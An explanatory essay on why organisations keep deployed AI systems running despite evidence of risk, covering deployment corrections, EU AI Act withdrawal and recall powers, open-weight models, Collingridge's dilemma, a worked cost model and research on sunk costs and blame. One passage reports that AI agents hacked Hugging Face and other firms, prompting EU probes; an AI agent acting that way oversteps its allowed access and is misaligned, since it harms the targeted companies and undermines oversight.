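# Why deployed AI systems are hard to switch off once nothing has visibly gone wrong

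## What switching off a deployed AI system involves, and when it is justified

An AI system counts as deployed once people use it for real work, such as answering customers, writing software, sorting benefit claims or reading medical scans. Withdrawal means ending that use or sharply restricting it. Organisations and governments often keep a system running after good reasons to stop have appeared, especially when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The several competing explanations for this concern the people in charge and their institutions, not whether a model would itself resist a shutdown.

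A deployed AI system usually involves two organisations. The developer builds the AI model, the trained program at the core of the system, and usually controls access to it. The deployer, such as a bank or a ministry, uses the model in its own work or products. Most deployers never hold a copy of the model. Their software uses a connection called an API (application programming interface) to send each request over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, and to receive the answer. Most ways of withdrawing a system depend on somebody controlling that connection.

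### From full use to none

A developer can restrict a deployed AI system without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures a developer can take into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown.

Short of shutting a model down, a developer can block abusive customers or admit only customers it has vetted. It can cap the number of requests per hour, which slows damage that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. It can filter the model's outputs or remove its access to web browsing and other tools. It can also forbid high-stakes uses, where the model's failure or sudden removal could do significant harm. Shutdown has degrees too. The developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that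 run it, destroy the model files, or bar any relaunch until an independent review approves one.

In a rollback, the developer moves users back to an earlier version. In a replacement, the developer or deployer moves them to a similar system, perhaps a competitor's. Both disrupt users less than removal because the work continues, which is also why neither counts as withdrawal. They help only if the system users move to doesn't have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues say a developer may also have to pull earlier versions if it cannot tell whether a rollback would solve the problem.

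### Who holds the switch

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every measure above, for a model it serves through its own interface | Copies outside its control |
| Cloud host (the company whose data centres run the model) | Stop offering the model, or cut power to the machines | The same model on another company's machines |
| Deployer | Stop its own use, or confine the model to some tasks | Use by other organisations |
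| Regulator | Require or request action from developers and deployers | The machines themselves, except through those companies |

A deployer can stop using a model whenever its contracts allow, and in the European Union it will sometimes have to. The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. If a deployer has reason to think that such a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 (in the European Commission's published text) requires it to inform the provider (roughly, the developer) and the authorities, and to suspend use, whether or not an accident has happened. This duty has not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for these systems, sixteen months later than the original one.

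Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 3 defines "withdrawal" and "recall" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Withdrawing an AI system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means having systems that deployers already hold returned, taken out of service or disabled.

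Under European Commission guidance, the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies, and holds recall and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover in reserve. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and the Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. In early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal probes could open that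 month over agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Although the law does not require a public accident before a recall, the Commission's public talk of recall followed several.

An operator may be able to switch off an AI system without being able to end the activity it is part of. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Several copies of a model may be running, and people or other software may already have acted on its outputs. An organisation can keep full legal authority over a system and still find it hard to intervene because it has no people, skills or older systems that could do the work without the AI.

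### Why nobody can recall an open model

All these measures work only if someone controls access to the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then run the model, train it further, and pass it on without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its download page, but it has no register of the copies and no way to disable them remotely.

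O'Brien and colleagues therefore confine their proposals to models behind an interface, and describe the same restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models. Leaking a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, so they advise developers to be careful about which partners hold the weights. Some partial measures can still limit the use of an open or leaked model. Large cloud hosts can refuse to run it, deployers can stop using it, and a regulator can act against companies that supply it commercially. These steps reduce overt, lawful use, but probably have the least effect on the users who cause the most concern.

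### Quiet cases and Collingridge's dilemma

Companies have sometimes withdrawn AI systems quickly. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts. In both cases, anyone could see what had gone wrong. O'Brien and colleagues cite both and add that neither model had been out long enough for other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull models as more applications come to rely on them.

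A quiet case is one in which there is evidence that a system is risky but no accident that outsiders can see. The evidence might be a test in which the model behaves dangerously, a pattern in the company's logs, or a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People who want the system withdrawn then have to argue that it might cause harm, while people who would lose by its withdrawal can reply that it has had no visible accidents. A model that tests well at release can also become riskier later, because users find new ways of working with it and connect it to new tools. O'Brien and colleagues count such later gains in ability as a separate source of risk.

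David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this timing problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, and that both conditions rarely hold at once. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are now plain, but changing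 how people build and use cars has become very hard.

Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to change at a late stage because they develop around one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds a political cause, the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continued use.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Genus and Stirling list related remedies from his work, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment as it develops. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a planner has to know roughly how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, and Collingridge held that nobody can know either early on. Croy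 answers that prediction is a matter of degree, and that planners should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue without requiring every option to be easy to correct.

The objection counts against a blanket rule for brand-new technologies. It is weaker for a single AI system in a quiet case, because there is by definition already some evidence of risk, and a deployer can estimate the cost of keeping trained staff or an old system in working order. The dilemma is also less severe for one product than for a whole technology such as the car. But Croy is right that the argument has to combine costs with probabilities at some point, and a simple rule shows where.

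### When withdrawal is worth it

An organisation should withdraw a system when

**p × H > B + S**

with all four quantities covering the same period, such as the coming year:

- *p* is the chance that the system causes serious harm in that period.
- *H* is the cost of that harm, to everyone it falls on.
- *B* is the benefit lost by doing without the system, compared with the fallback.
- *S* is the switching cost: what it takes to move to the fallback, including output lost during the change.

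The left side is the expected harm, which combines the probability of harm and its severity, as the AI Act's definition of risk does. Strictly, it should include only harm that withdrawal would prevent. If the fallback has dangers of its own, *p* is the difference between the system's probability of harm and the fallback's. If copies of an open model will keep running elsewhere, the harm they do does not count in favour of switching off this one. Money already spent on building or buying the system appears on neither side, because no choice made now can recover it.

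Here is an example with invented numbers. A health insurer uses an AI model to decide which claims to pay. Based on new tests, the estimated chance of a serious failure is 2% a year. Such a failure would be a wave of wrongful refusals that goes unnoticed for months, and it would cost €200 million, so the expected harm is €4 million a year. The model saves €1.5 million a year compared with human claims handlers. These figures stay fixed while the switching cost, *S*, rises. Three months after launch, *S* is €0.5 million because the claims handlers are still in their jobs and the old software still runs. After two years, *S* is €3 million because the insurer would have to hire and train people again. After five years, *S* is €9 million because the billing, fraud and customer-service systems all take data from the model.

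| Time since launch | *S* | *B* + *S* over one year | Answer over one year (*p* × *H* = €4m) | *B* + *S* over three years | Answer over three years (*p* × *H* ≈ €12m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | €0.5m | €2m | Withdraw | €5m | Withdraw |
| 2 years | €3m | €4.5m | Keep | €7.5m | Withdraw |
| 5 years | €9m | €10.5m | Keep | €13.5m | Keep |

On a one-year view, the right decision changes from switching the system off to keeping it on once *S* passes €2.5 million, even though the system has become no safer. The insurer that waited calculates correctly at year two, but it can no longer switch the system off as cheaply as it could have at three months. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma.

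The decision also depends on how far ahead the insurer looks, because it pays *S* once, while the expected harm and the lost benefit recur every year. At the two-year mark, an insurer that looks one year ahead keeps the model, and one that looks three years ahead withdraws it. If *S* stays at €3 million and the insurer repeats the one-year comparison each January, it will keep the model every time. Expected harm exceeds the model's savings by €2.5 million a year, so within two years the insurer will have lost more, on average, than the switch would have cost.

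Partial measures are also an option. Suppose that at the two-year mark the insurer could take only the largest claims away from the model. This would remove €3 million of the €4 million in expected annual harm, at a cost of €0.4 million in lost savings and €0.5 million in switching. It would clearly be worthwhile even over one year, when full removal would not be. An organisation that compares only full use with full removal can therefore make the wrong decision even if its figures are accurate.

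Estimates of these quantities are seldom good, and *p* is the least reliable when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Rival explanations of why organisations keep risky systems differ over what goes wrong with the figures. One is that decision makers give *B* and *S* too much weight because they will feel both as losses, and that they also count money already spent. Another is that whoever stops a system has to answer for *B* and *S*, while nobody gets credit for preventing an accident, so the person deciding has little reason to give *p* × *H* its full weight. A third explanation, which does not assume poor judgement, is that *S* itself rises as other people and systems come to rely on the model, sometimes without its owner knowing. Sceptics doubt that the distortion is large. They argue that organisations do withdraw systems when the case is good, and that many of those that keep a risky one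 do so because *B* + *S* really is larger than *p* × *H*.

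## The view that decision makers misjudge losses and past spending

Three months after launch, the insurer in the example above could avoid €4 million a year in expected harm by dropping its model, at a cost of €2 million in lost savings and switching costs. Many psychologists would still expect its managers to keep the model. They think people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, prefer leaving things alone to changing them, and hate to see past spending go to waste. These tendencies would all favour the system already running even if the managers had accurate figures and no personal stake in the outcome, which separates this view from explanations based on careers or elections.

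### Why a good trade can feel like a bad one

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), which tried to describe how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people look at changes from a reference point, normally what they have now, rather than at the total wealth they end up with, as economists usually assumed.

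In one of their tests, people imagined being given 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. 84% took the certain 500. Another group imagined being given 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% of them gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. They answered differently because one question presented gains and the other losses.

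Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this. Their "value function" gives the weight a person attaches to a change:

- for a gain of *x*: **v = x^0.88**
- for a loss of *x*: **v = −2.25 × x^0.88**

The exponent of 0.88 means that each further euro matters slightly less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient, written λ (lambda), is 2.25, the median among 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The median student would accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if they could win at least $202.

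In the insurer's case, the managers already have the model, so they count the lost savings and switching costs as a loss of €2 million and the avoided harm as a gain of €4 million. In millions of euros, the gain gets a weight of 4^0.88, or 3.39, and the loss gets 2.25 × 2^0.88, or 4.14. Switching the model off would therefore feel like a bad trade to them, even though it is worth €2 million to the company, unless the avoided harm passed €5 million. A company that had never installed the model would weigh savings of €1.5 million as a gain against €4 million of expected harm as a loss, and would readily turn the model down.

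This result depends on managers treating the avoided harm as a gain, though. They could instead see a choice between losing €2 million for certain and taking a 2% chance of losing €200 million. Loss aversion then doesn't affect the choice, because λ multiplies both sides equally, but people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight still does. Kahneman and Tversky found that 83% of respondents would rather lose 5 for certain than run a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing 5,000, a choice much like buying insurance. On the 1992 estimates, a 2% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 6%, so the insurer's managers ought to be keen to switch the model off.

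Prospect theory therefore predicts inertia only if managers think of the avoided accident as a bonus or leave it out of the comparison. Kahneman and Tversky observe that people sometimes ignore highly unlikely events instead of overweighting them. This may be one of the things a visible accident changes, since it is easier to treat a risk as zero when nobody has seen it happen.

### Leaving things as they are

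Status quo bias is a preference for the current arrangement just because it is the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser named it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among several investments. Some read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of them, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. More people chose that investment when the money was already in it than when it was one new option among others. Harvard staff showed the same pattern in their real health insurance choices. Long-serving staff mostly stayed in their old plans, while new staff were more likely to pick newer ones.

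Loss aversion could produce this bias, because leaving the current option means losing its advantages. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) lists inertia among the other explanations. If managers keep an AI system only because nobody has put the question on an agenda, a contract that expires unless they renew it might be enough, but if they dread losing what the system does, somebody has to change how they weigh that loss against the benefits of switching it off.

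Withdrawing a system also requires someone to act, while keeping it usually does not. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm that follows from not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron demonstrated it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) by asking participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept the vaccine if it killed up to 9 in 10,000, yet most participants set their limit well below that.

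If a hospital switches off its software for reading scans and a tired radiologist misses a fatal tumour the following week, the death follows from the hospital's decision. If the software had stayed on and missed the tumour, the death would look more like something that simply happened.

Omission bias can reverse once something has gone wrong. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) asked people to compare two football coaches, one who changed his team and one who didn't, both of whom then lost. When people knew nothing about earlier matches, most expected the coach who had made changes to feel more regret. When they learned that both teams had also lost the previous match, only about three in ten did. People expect a coach to act after a defeat. If the same holds for managers, an accident adds evidence about the risk and also makes them expect to regret inaction more than action. When nothing has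 visibly gone wrong, they would expect to regret switching the system off more than leaving it on.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that has been spent and can't be recovered, so the rule for withdrawal leaves it out. Suppose the insurer spent €6 million building its claims model. Managers who see withdrawal as wasting that money may add it to the €2 million that withdrawal would actually cost. The €8 million total would then outweigh the €4 million of expected harm.

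The best-known evidence that people reason this way comes from Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at Ohio University's theatre for the normal $15, $13 or $8, in random order. They told those who paid less that the discount was a promotion. After leaving out six people who had bought as couples, they collected ticket stubs at every performance and counted how many each person used.

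| Price paid | People | Tickets used per person, first five plays | Tickets used per person, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Everyone held the same tickets once they had paid, so price should have made no difference to attendance. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets on average than those who had received a discount. This well-known result is weaker than its reputation, because price had no statistically significant effect over the whole season, and the first-half difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one.

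Arkes and Blumer got much larger differences from questionnaires. Some students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane that was also invisible to radar. When asked whether to spend the last 10% of the budget, 41 out of 48 said yes. Other students imagined that the company had spent nothing yet and was considering putting $1 million into building such a plane against the same rival, and only 10 out of 60 said yes.

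In another questionnaire, the students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A bankrupt competitor then offered to sell them a printing press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their own and half as expensive to run. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 77% chose to buy the press, compared with only 53% when it had gone on a new press of their own. Several of those who refused explained that they already had a good, expensive new press. A deployer that has just paid to install one AI model could refuse a safer and cheaper replacement for the same reason.

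Past spending may distort people's forecasts of success as well as their decisions. In a repeat of the plane questionnaire, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among students whose scenario said the money had already been spent, and 34% among the others. If this carries over to AI, sponsors of an expensive system will tend to overrate its benefits before anyone compares them with the risks.

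Arkes and Blumer attribute these results to a wish not to appear wasteful, since stopping means admitting that the earlier money achieved nothing. Another explanation comes from prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky describe someone who has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a certain 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. A person who has not yet come to terms with the loss sees this as a choice between a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing either 2,000 or nothing, and so gambles more readily than someone starting afresh.

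Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested the effect of personal responsibility. Business students played an executive awarding research money to one of two company divisions. Some made the first award themselves, while others were told that a predecessor had made it. All then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the averages in the other three groups were between $8 million and $10 million. Putting more into a course of action after bad news about it is now called escalation of commitment, and Staw attributed it to people's need to justify their earlier choices. The students had no careers at stake in the exercise, so incentives alone cannot easily explain the result.

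### How strong the effects are

Loss aversion looks smaller in later research than it did among Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955. The typical estimate is lower because some very high estimates raise the mean. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), gives a median of 1.69. It also describes two narrower reviews. One covers consumers' brand choices and has a basic estimate of 1.49. In the other, Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 19 sets of gambling experiments and got 1.31.

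These differences are large enough to change the insurer's decision at three months. The avoided harm of €4 million gets a weight of 3.39 throughout because it counts as a gain.

| Estimate of λ | Weight of losing €2 million | How the insurer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 4.14 | Keep |
| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues, mean) | 3.60 | Keep |
| 1.69 (Brown and colleagues, median) | 3.11 | Withdraw |
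| 1.31 (Walasek and colleagues) | 2.41 | Withdraw |
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 1.84 | Withdraw |

Withdrawing the insurer's system would avoid harm worth twice the cost, which is close to the ratio at which loss aversion stops blocking withdrawal. If the avoided harm were three times the cost, managers would withdraw the system even if they were as loss-averse as the 1992 estimate suggests. Loss aversion of the size that researchers have measured can block a moderately worthwhile withdrawal, but it cannot by itself explain why an organisation keeps a system whose expected harm is many times the cost of removing it.

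People also vary widely around these averages. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, found that about half of American adults were "loss tolerant", meaning willing to take bets that lose money on average. When offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60% of a representative sample accepted, compared with 28% of university students. Economists whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected about 30% in both groups.

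This weakens the psychological view less than it seems to. Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion more often among people who scored high on tests of cognitive ability, and young adults with a college education answered much as the students did. The people who decide about AI systems in banks and ministries are probably more like those groups than like the general public. Still, the surveys used small bets and limited what participants could lose, which makes them very different from a decision about an employer's claims software.

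In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) review the evidence for loss aversion as a general principle and conclude that, on balance, losses have no more impact than gains. In a Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal accepts that people often fear a large loss more than they want an equal gain, but sees nothing irrational in this when losing $10,000 would leave them without a home and winning it would pay for a holiday. He also argues that the sunk-cost effect is not evidence for loss aversion, because loss aversion requires a comparison of losses with gains. Someone may finish a bad project because they are reluctant to admit a loss, even if they don't weigh losses more heavily than gains.

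Other researchers have answered that loss aversion depends on circumstances. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, find Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their broader message worthwhile. The size of the stake seems to matter. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records five studies with 2,001 participants in which Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts. The reference point matters too. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, point out that people may measure losses from something other than the status quo, or from several points at once. A hospital board that expected to own a safe system might treat a bad test result as a loss it has already suffered, and welcome a chance to end it.

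Gal's point about homes and holidays also applies to organisations. If removing a system would stop an insurer from paying claims for a month, managers who dread that loss may be judging its size correctly.

The sunk-cost effect has held up better on average, though it varies widely. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results from research between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider moderate. At that size, about 69% of people with a large sunk cost would lean further towards continuing than the average person with little or none.

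Some careful studies did not find that past spending sways later decisions. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in Zambia, in which Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold households a water purifier at different prices and saw no sign that those who paid more used it more. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), players spent part of their budget sailing to islands to dig for treasure. Most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

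Arkes and Blumer's own results give a reason for caution about attributing choices to sunk cost. In one questionnaire, they asked students to imagine having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. The $100 trip was chosen by 54% of students. When Arkes and Blumer instead described both trips as free prizes worth the same amounts, 51% still chose the more expensive one. Nobody in that version had spent anything, so something other than sunk cost must explain most of the preference, perhaps a feeling that a more expensive trip must be better.

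The plane questionnaire has a different weakness. Finishing the partly built plane cost $1 million, while building the same plane from nothing would have cost $10 million in the version Arkes and Blumer ran as a check. A student who cared only about future costs could reasonably find finishing the plane a better buy. Roth and colleagues note that other researchers have made a similar complaint, that many experiments do not separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being nearly finished. A deployed AI system is already finished, so any part of the measured effect that comes from being close to completion should not apply to it.

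Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into a project. Past spending had a similar average effect on both, at 0.58 and 0.44 standard deviations respectively. The effect on using a purchase weakened with time since payment, which fits the theatre experiment, where it had disappeared by the second half of the season. But for projects, a long delay between the first investment and the later decision was associated with a stronger effect.

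If a company bought an AI system once and left it alone, managers' attachment to the purchase price should fade within a year or so. If the company pays every year for upgrades, integration and retraining, each payment renews the attachment and gives managers another decision to justify. The second pattern seems more typical of large AI deployments, but nobody appears to have directly measured sunk-cost effects in them.

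People also escalate for reasons other than past spending. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on escalation, in which scholars had proposed various theories and examined many possible causes. Roth and colleagues cite it for this point. Escalation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an organisation's managers fell for the sunk-cost fallacy.

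### When past spending is a good reason to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational to take sunk costs into account in many situations, because past spending can carry information, people have reputations to protect, and money and time are limited.

Each of these can apply to an AI system. If a bank spent heavily on a fraud model, its experts presumably thought the model was worth a great deal, and a newcomer who knows nothing else should take that into account. If a ministry abandons projects easily, suppliers may charge it more or staff may stop putting effort into new ones. And a company that has used up its budget on one system may have no money for another, so switching off the current one would leave it with no system.

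*Mnemonomics* (2011), a paper on the origin of sunk-cost bias, treats sunk costs as an aid to memory. People who can't fully recall why they began a project can use the amount they invested as a clue to how promising it once looked. In the paper's experiment, participants with limited information about their earlier reasons became more likely to continue after high spending, while those with full information tended to become less likely to. Organisations also lose this information as staff leave and files go missing, so a manager who inherits an AI system may have little evidence of its original promise except what it cost.

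The argument is sound within limits, but it is weakest when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The size of an investment shows how valuable the people who approved it expected the system to be. They did not have the new evidence of risk, such as a dangerous test result, so their spending is not evidence about a fault that nobody had yet discovered. A manager can reasonably use past spending to raise an estimate of the system's benefits, provided the manager also lets the test result raise the estimate of its harm.

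The argument from reputation is harder to dismiss, because a manager who worries that switching a system off will look wasteful may be right that others will think so. In that case, keeping it running is a sensible response to other people's misjudgement, or to the rewards an employer sets, and teaching the manager about sunk costs won't change the decision.

### From individuals to organisations

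Most of this evidence comes from individuals, often students, answering questions about imaginary companies. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, points out that escalation experiments usually describe a simple project at a single moment. Real decisions to keep a system take months and involve budget rounds, committees and outside advice. Several people looking at the same figures might correct one another's mistakes, but they might also share the same starting point, and a committee that approved a system has a collective decision to defend.

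In a study of real organisations, Staw and Hoang (1995) found that American professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft (the annual selection of new players), even after allowing for how well the players had performed since. A team that uses an early pick gives up the chance to choose someone else, so this looks like a sunk-cost effect among well-paid professionals with good data. But McAfee and colleagues' argument about information also applies here, because draft position may reflect talent that the performance statistics miss.

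Politicians talk as if past spending mattered. In 1981, when the US Congress reviewed funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer, who quote the speech, concede that he may have had other motives, but they find it telling that he expected this argument to persuade people. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to use the effect deliberately. He said the industry should start building plants before opponents noticed, because with a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground "no one in their right mind will stop us".

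Remarks like these show that people expect sunk-cost arguments to work, but not that the projects continued because of them. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who is sceptical about sunk costs in organisations, objects that we would need a great deal more information about a corporate price war to call it a mistake. Research on information systems has the same difficulty. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov sort the proposed causes of escalation into an irrational model and a rational one, but an overdue software project may fit both when seen from outside.

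The psychological view makes a prediction that could help to tell the explanations apart. Suppose two companies run the same AI model with the same risks, savings and switching costs, but one paid three times as much for it. That company should keep the model longer if past spending biases managers, but the price should make no difference if only present costs and benefits matter. If the price difference came from a discount unrelated to quality, like the one at the Ohio theatre, it would also rule out the possibility that the higher price signals a better product.

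### What helps people stop

Teaching people about sunk costs does not seem to help much. Roth and colleagues found that the sunk cost effect was not clearly smaller among people familiar with economic decisions. Results vary between individual studies, however. In one by Fennema and Perkins (2008), business students and accountants made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a property project.

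A more promising remedy is to have someone other than the original sponsor decide whether to continue. This follows directly from Staw's experiment, in which students who had inherited a failing division gave it less money than those who had chosen it themselves. Arkes and Blumer's evidence is more mixed. When they rewrote the plane questionnaire to be about someone else's company, the share who wanted to finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. A similar change to the ski-trip questionnaire made no difference, and they drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

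*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested the idea in a working organisation, because most of the earlier support had come from students. It found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but none for another common recommendation, reducing the risk of the project failing.

For an AI system, this would mean that someone other than the executive who bought it chairs the review of whether to keep it. The new reviewer has no earlier choice to justify, but the system is still working and the reviewer may prefer to leave it in place. It may help to ask first whether the organisation would install the system today, given what it now knows, and only then to subtract the real cost of switching. This question makes a company without the system the reference point, and from that point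 the insurer's trade looked obvious. An outside reviewer will also know less about the project, so the original team has to supply the evidence even if it does not make the decision.

Denver's airport baggage system shows how such a retreat can happen. In 1992 the city hired BAE Automated Systems to build an automated baggage system for its entire new airport for about $193 million. Computer-controlled carts on rails would carry luggage between the terminal and three concourses. The airport was due to open in October 1993, but the baggage system wasn't ready, and the city postponed the opening several times at a cost of roughly $1 million a day. In spring 1994 the city invited journalists to a test, where the carts tore bags open and scattered their contents.

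Montealegre and Keil, in *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000), divide the city's change of course into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the existing plan, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit. The mayor, Wellington Webb, brought in a German consulting firm, Logplan, to assess the system. In August 1994 he announced that the city would build a conventional system of tugs and baggage carts for about $50 million. The airport opened in February 1995, sixteen months late, with the automated system confined to a single concourse.

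Denver only partly followed the advice to separate responsibilities. Consultants provided the fresh judgement, but the final decision stayed with Webb, who had a stake in the original plan because the contract dated from his time as mayor. The tugs and carts probably mattered as much as the consultants, because they gave the city something to switch to. The failure was also obvious, since reporters had seen it and the empty airport was costing the city money every day. United Airlines, which used the remaining concourse, kept its part of the automated system running for another ten years. It gave the system up in 2005, expecting to save about $1 million a month in maintenance.

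## The view that nobody is rewarded for stopping what has not failed

Denver's mayor could give up on most of the automated baggage system because reporters had watched it tear bags open. The insurer's managers have no such visible failure to point to. Even if they had none of the biases that psychologists describe, and accepted that the model causes €4 million a year in expected harm, they could still decide to keep it, because most of the harm would fall on other people while they would have to answer for the cost of withdrawing it. On this view, risky systems stay in use because of how organisations hand out praise, promotion and blame, so better judgement alone would change little.

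### Why a successful withdrawal leaves no trace

If an executive switches off the insurer's model three months after launch, the €2 million cost appears in that year's accounts, and the executive's signature is on the decision. After that, what outsiders see depends on whether a failure was coming.

| | A serious failure was coming that year (2% chance) | No serious failure was coming (98% chance) |
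|---|---|---|
| Executive withdraws the model | €2 million cost, no accident | €2 million cost, no accident |
| Executive keeps the model | €200 million accident | Savings, no accident |

If the executive withdraws the model, nobody can tell whether that prevented a disaster or wasted €2 million. The only way to find out would be to run the year again with the model on. Watching a competitor doesn't help much. A rival insurer that keeps an identical model has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a serious failure, and about an 82% chance of getting through ten years, so its experience will usually make the withdrawal look unnecessary.

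The attribution asymmetry is that the losses from stopping a system are visible and traceable to a particular person, while the harm avoided is invisible and credited to nobody. An executive who keeps the model running takes credit for the savings in an ordinary year. In a bad year, the blame spreads to the supplier, the staff who tested the model and the committee that approved it. An executive who expects to change jobs after three years also has a 94% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong.

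The rule for withdrawal compared *p* × *H* with *B* + *S*. For the executive personally, the comparison becomes

**d × p × H > a × (B + S)**

where *a* is the share of the withdrawal's cost that the executive has to answer for, and *d* is the share of an accident's harm. If the executive answers for the whole cost but only a quarter of any accident, the left side is €1 million and the right side is €2 million. The executive keeps the model without having misjudged anything. Credit for prevention would add something to the left side, but when nobody can see what the executive prevented, there is no credit to add.

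### Maintenance that nobody notices

Factories have the same difficulty with maintenance. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They had spent a decade on more than a dozen detailed case studies, trying to learn why companies' improvement programmes so often fade.

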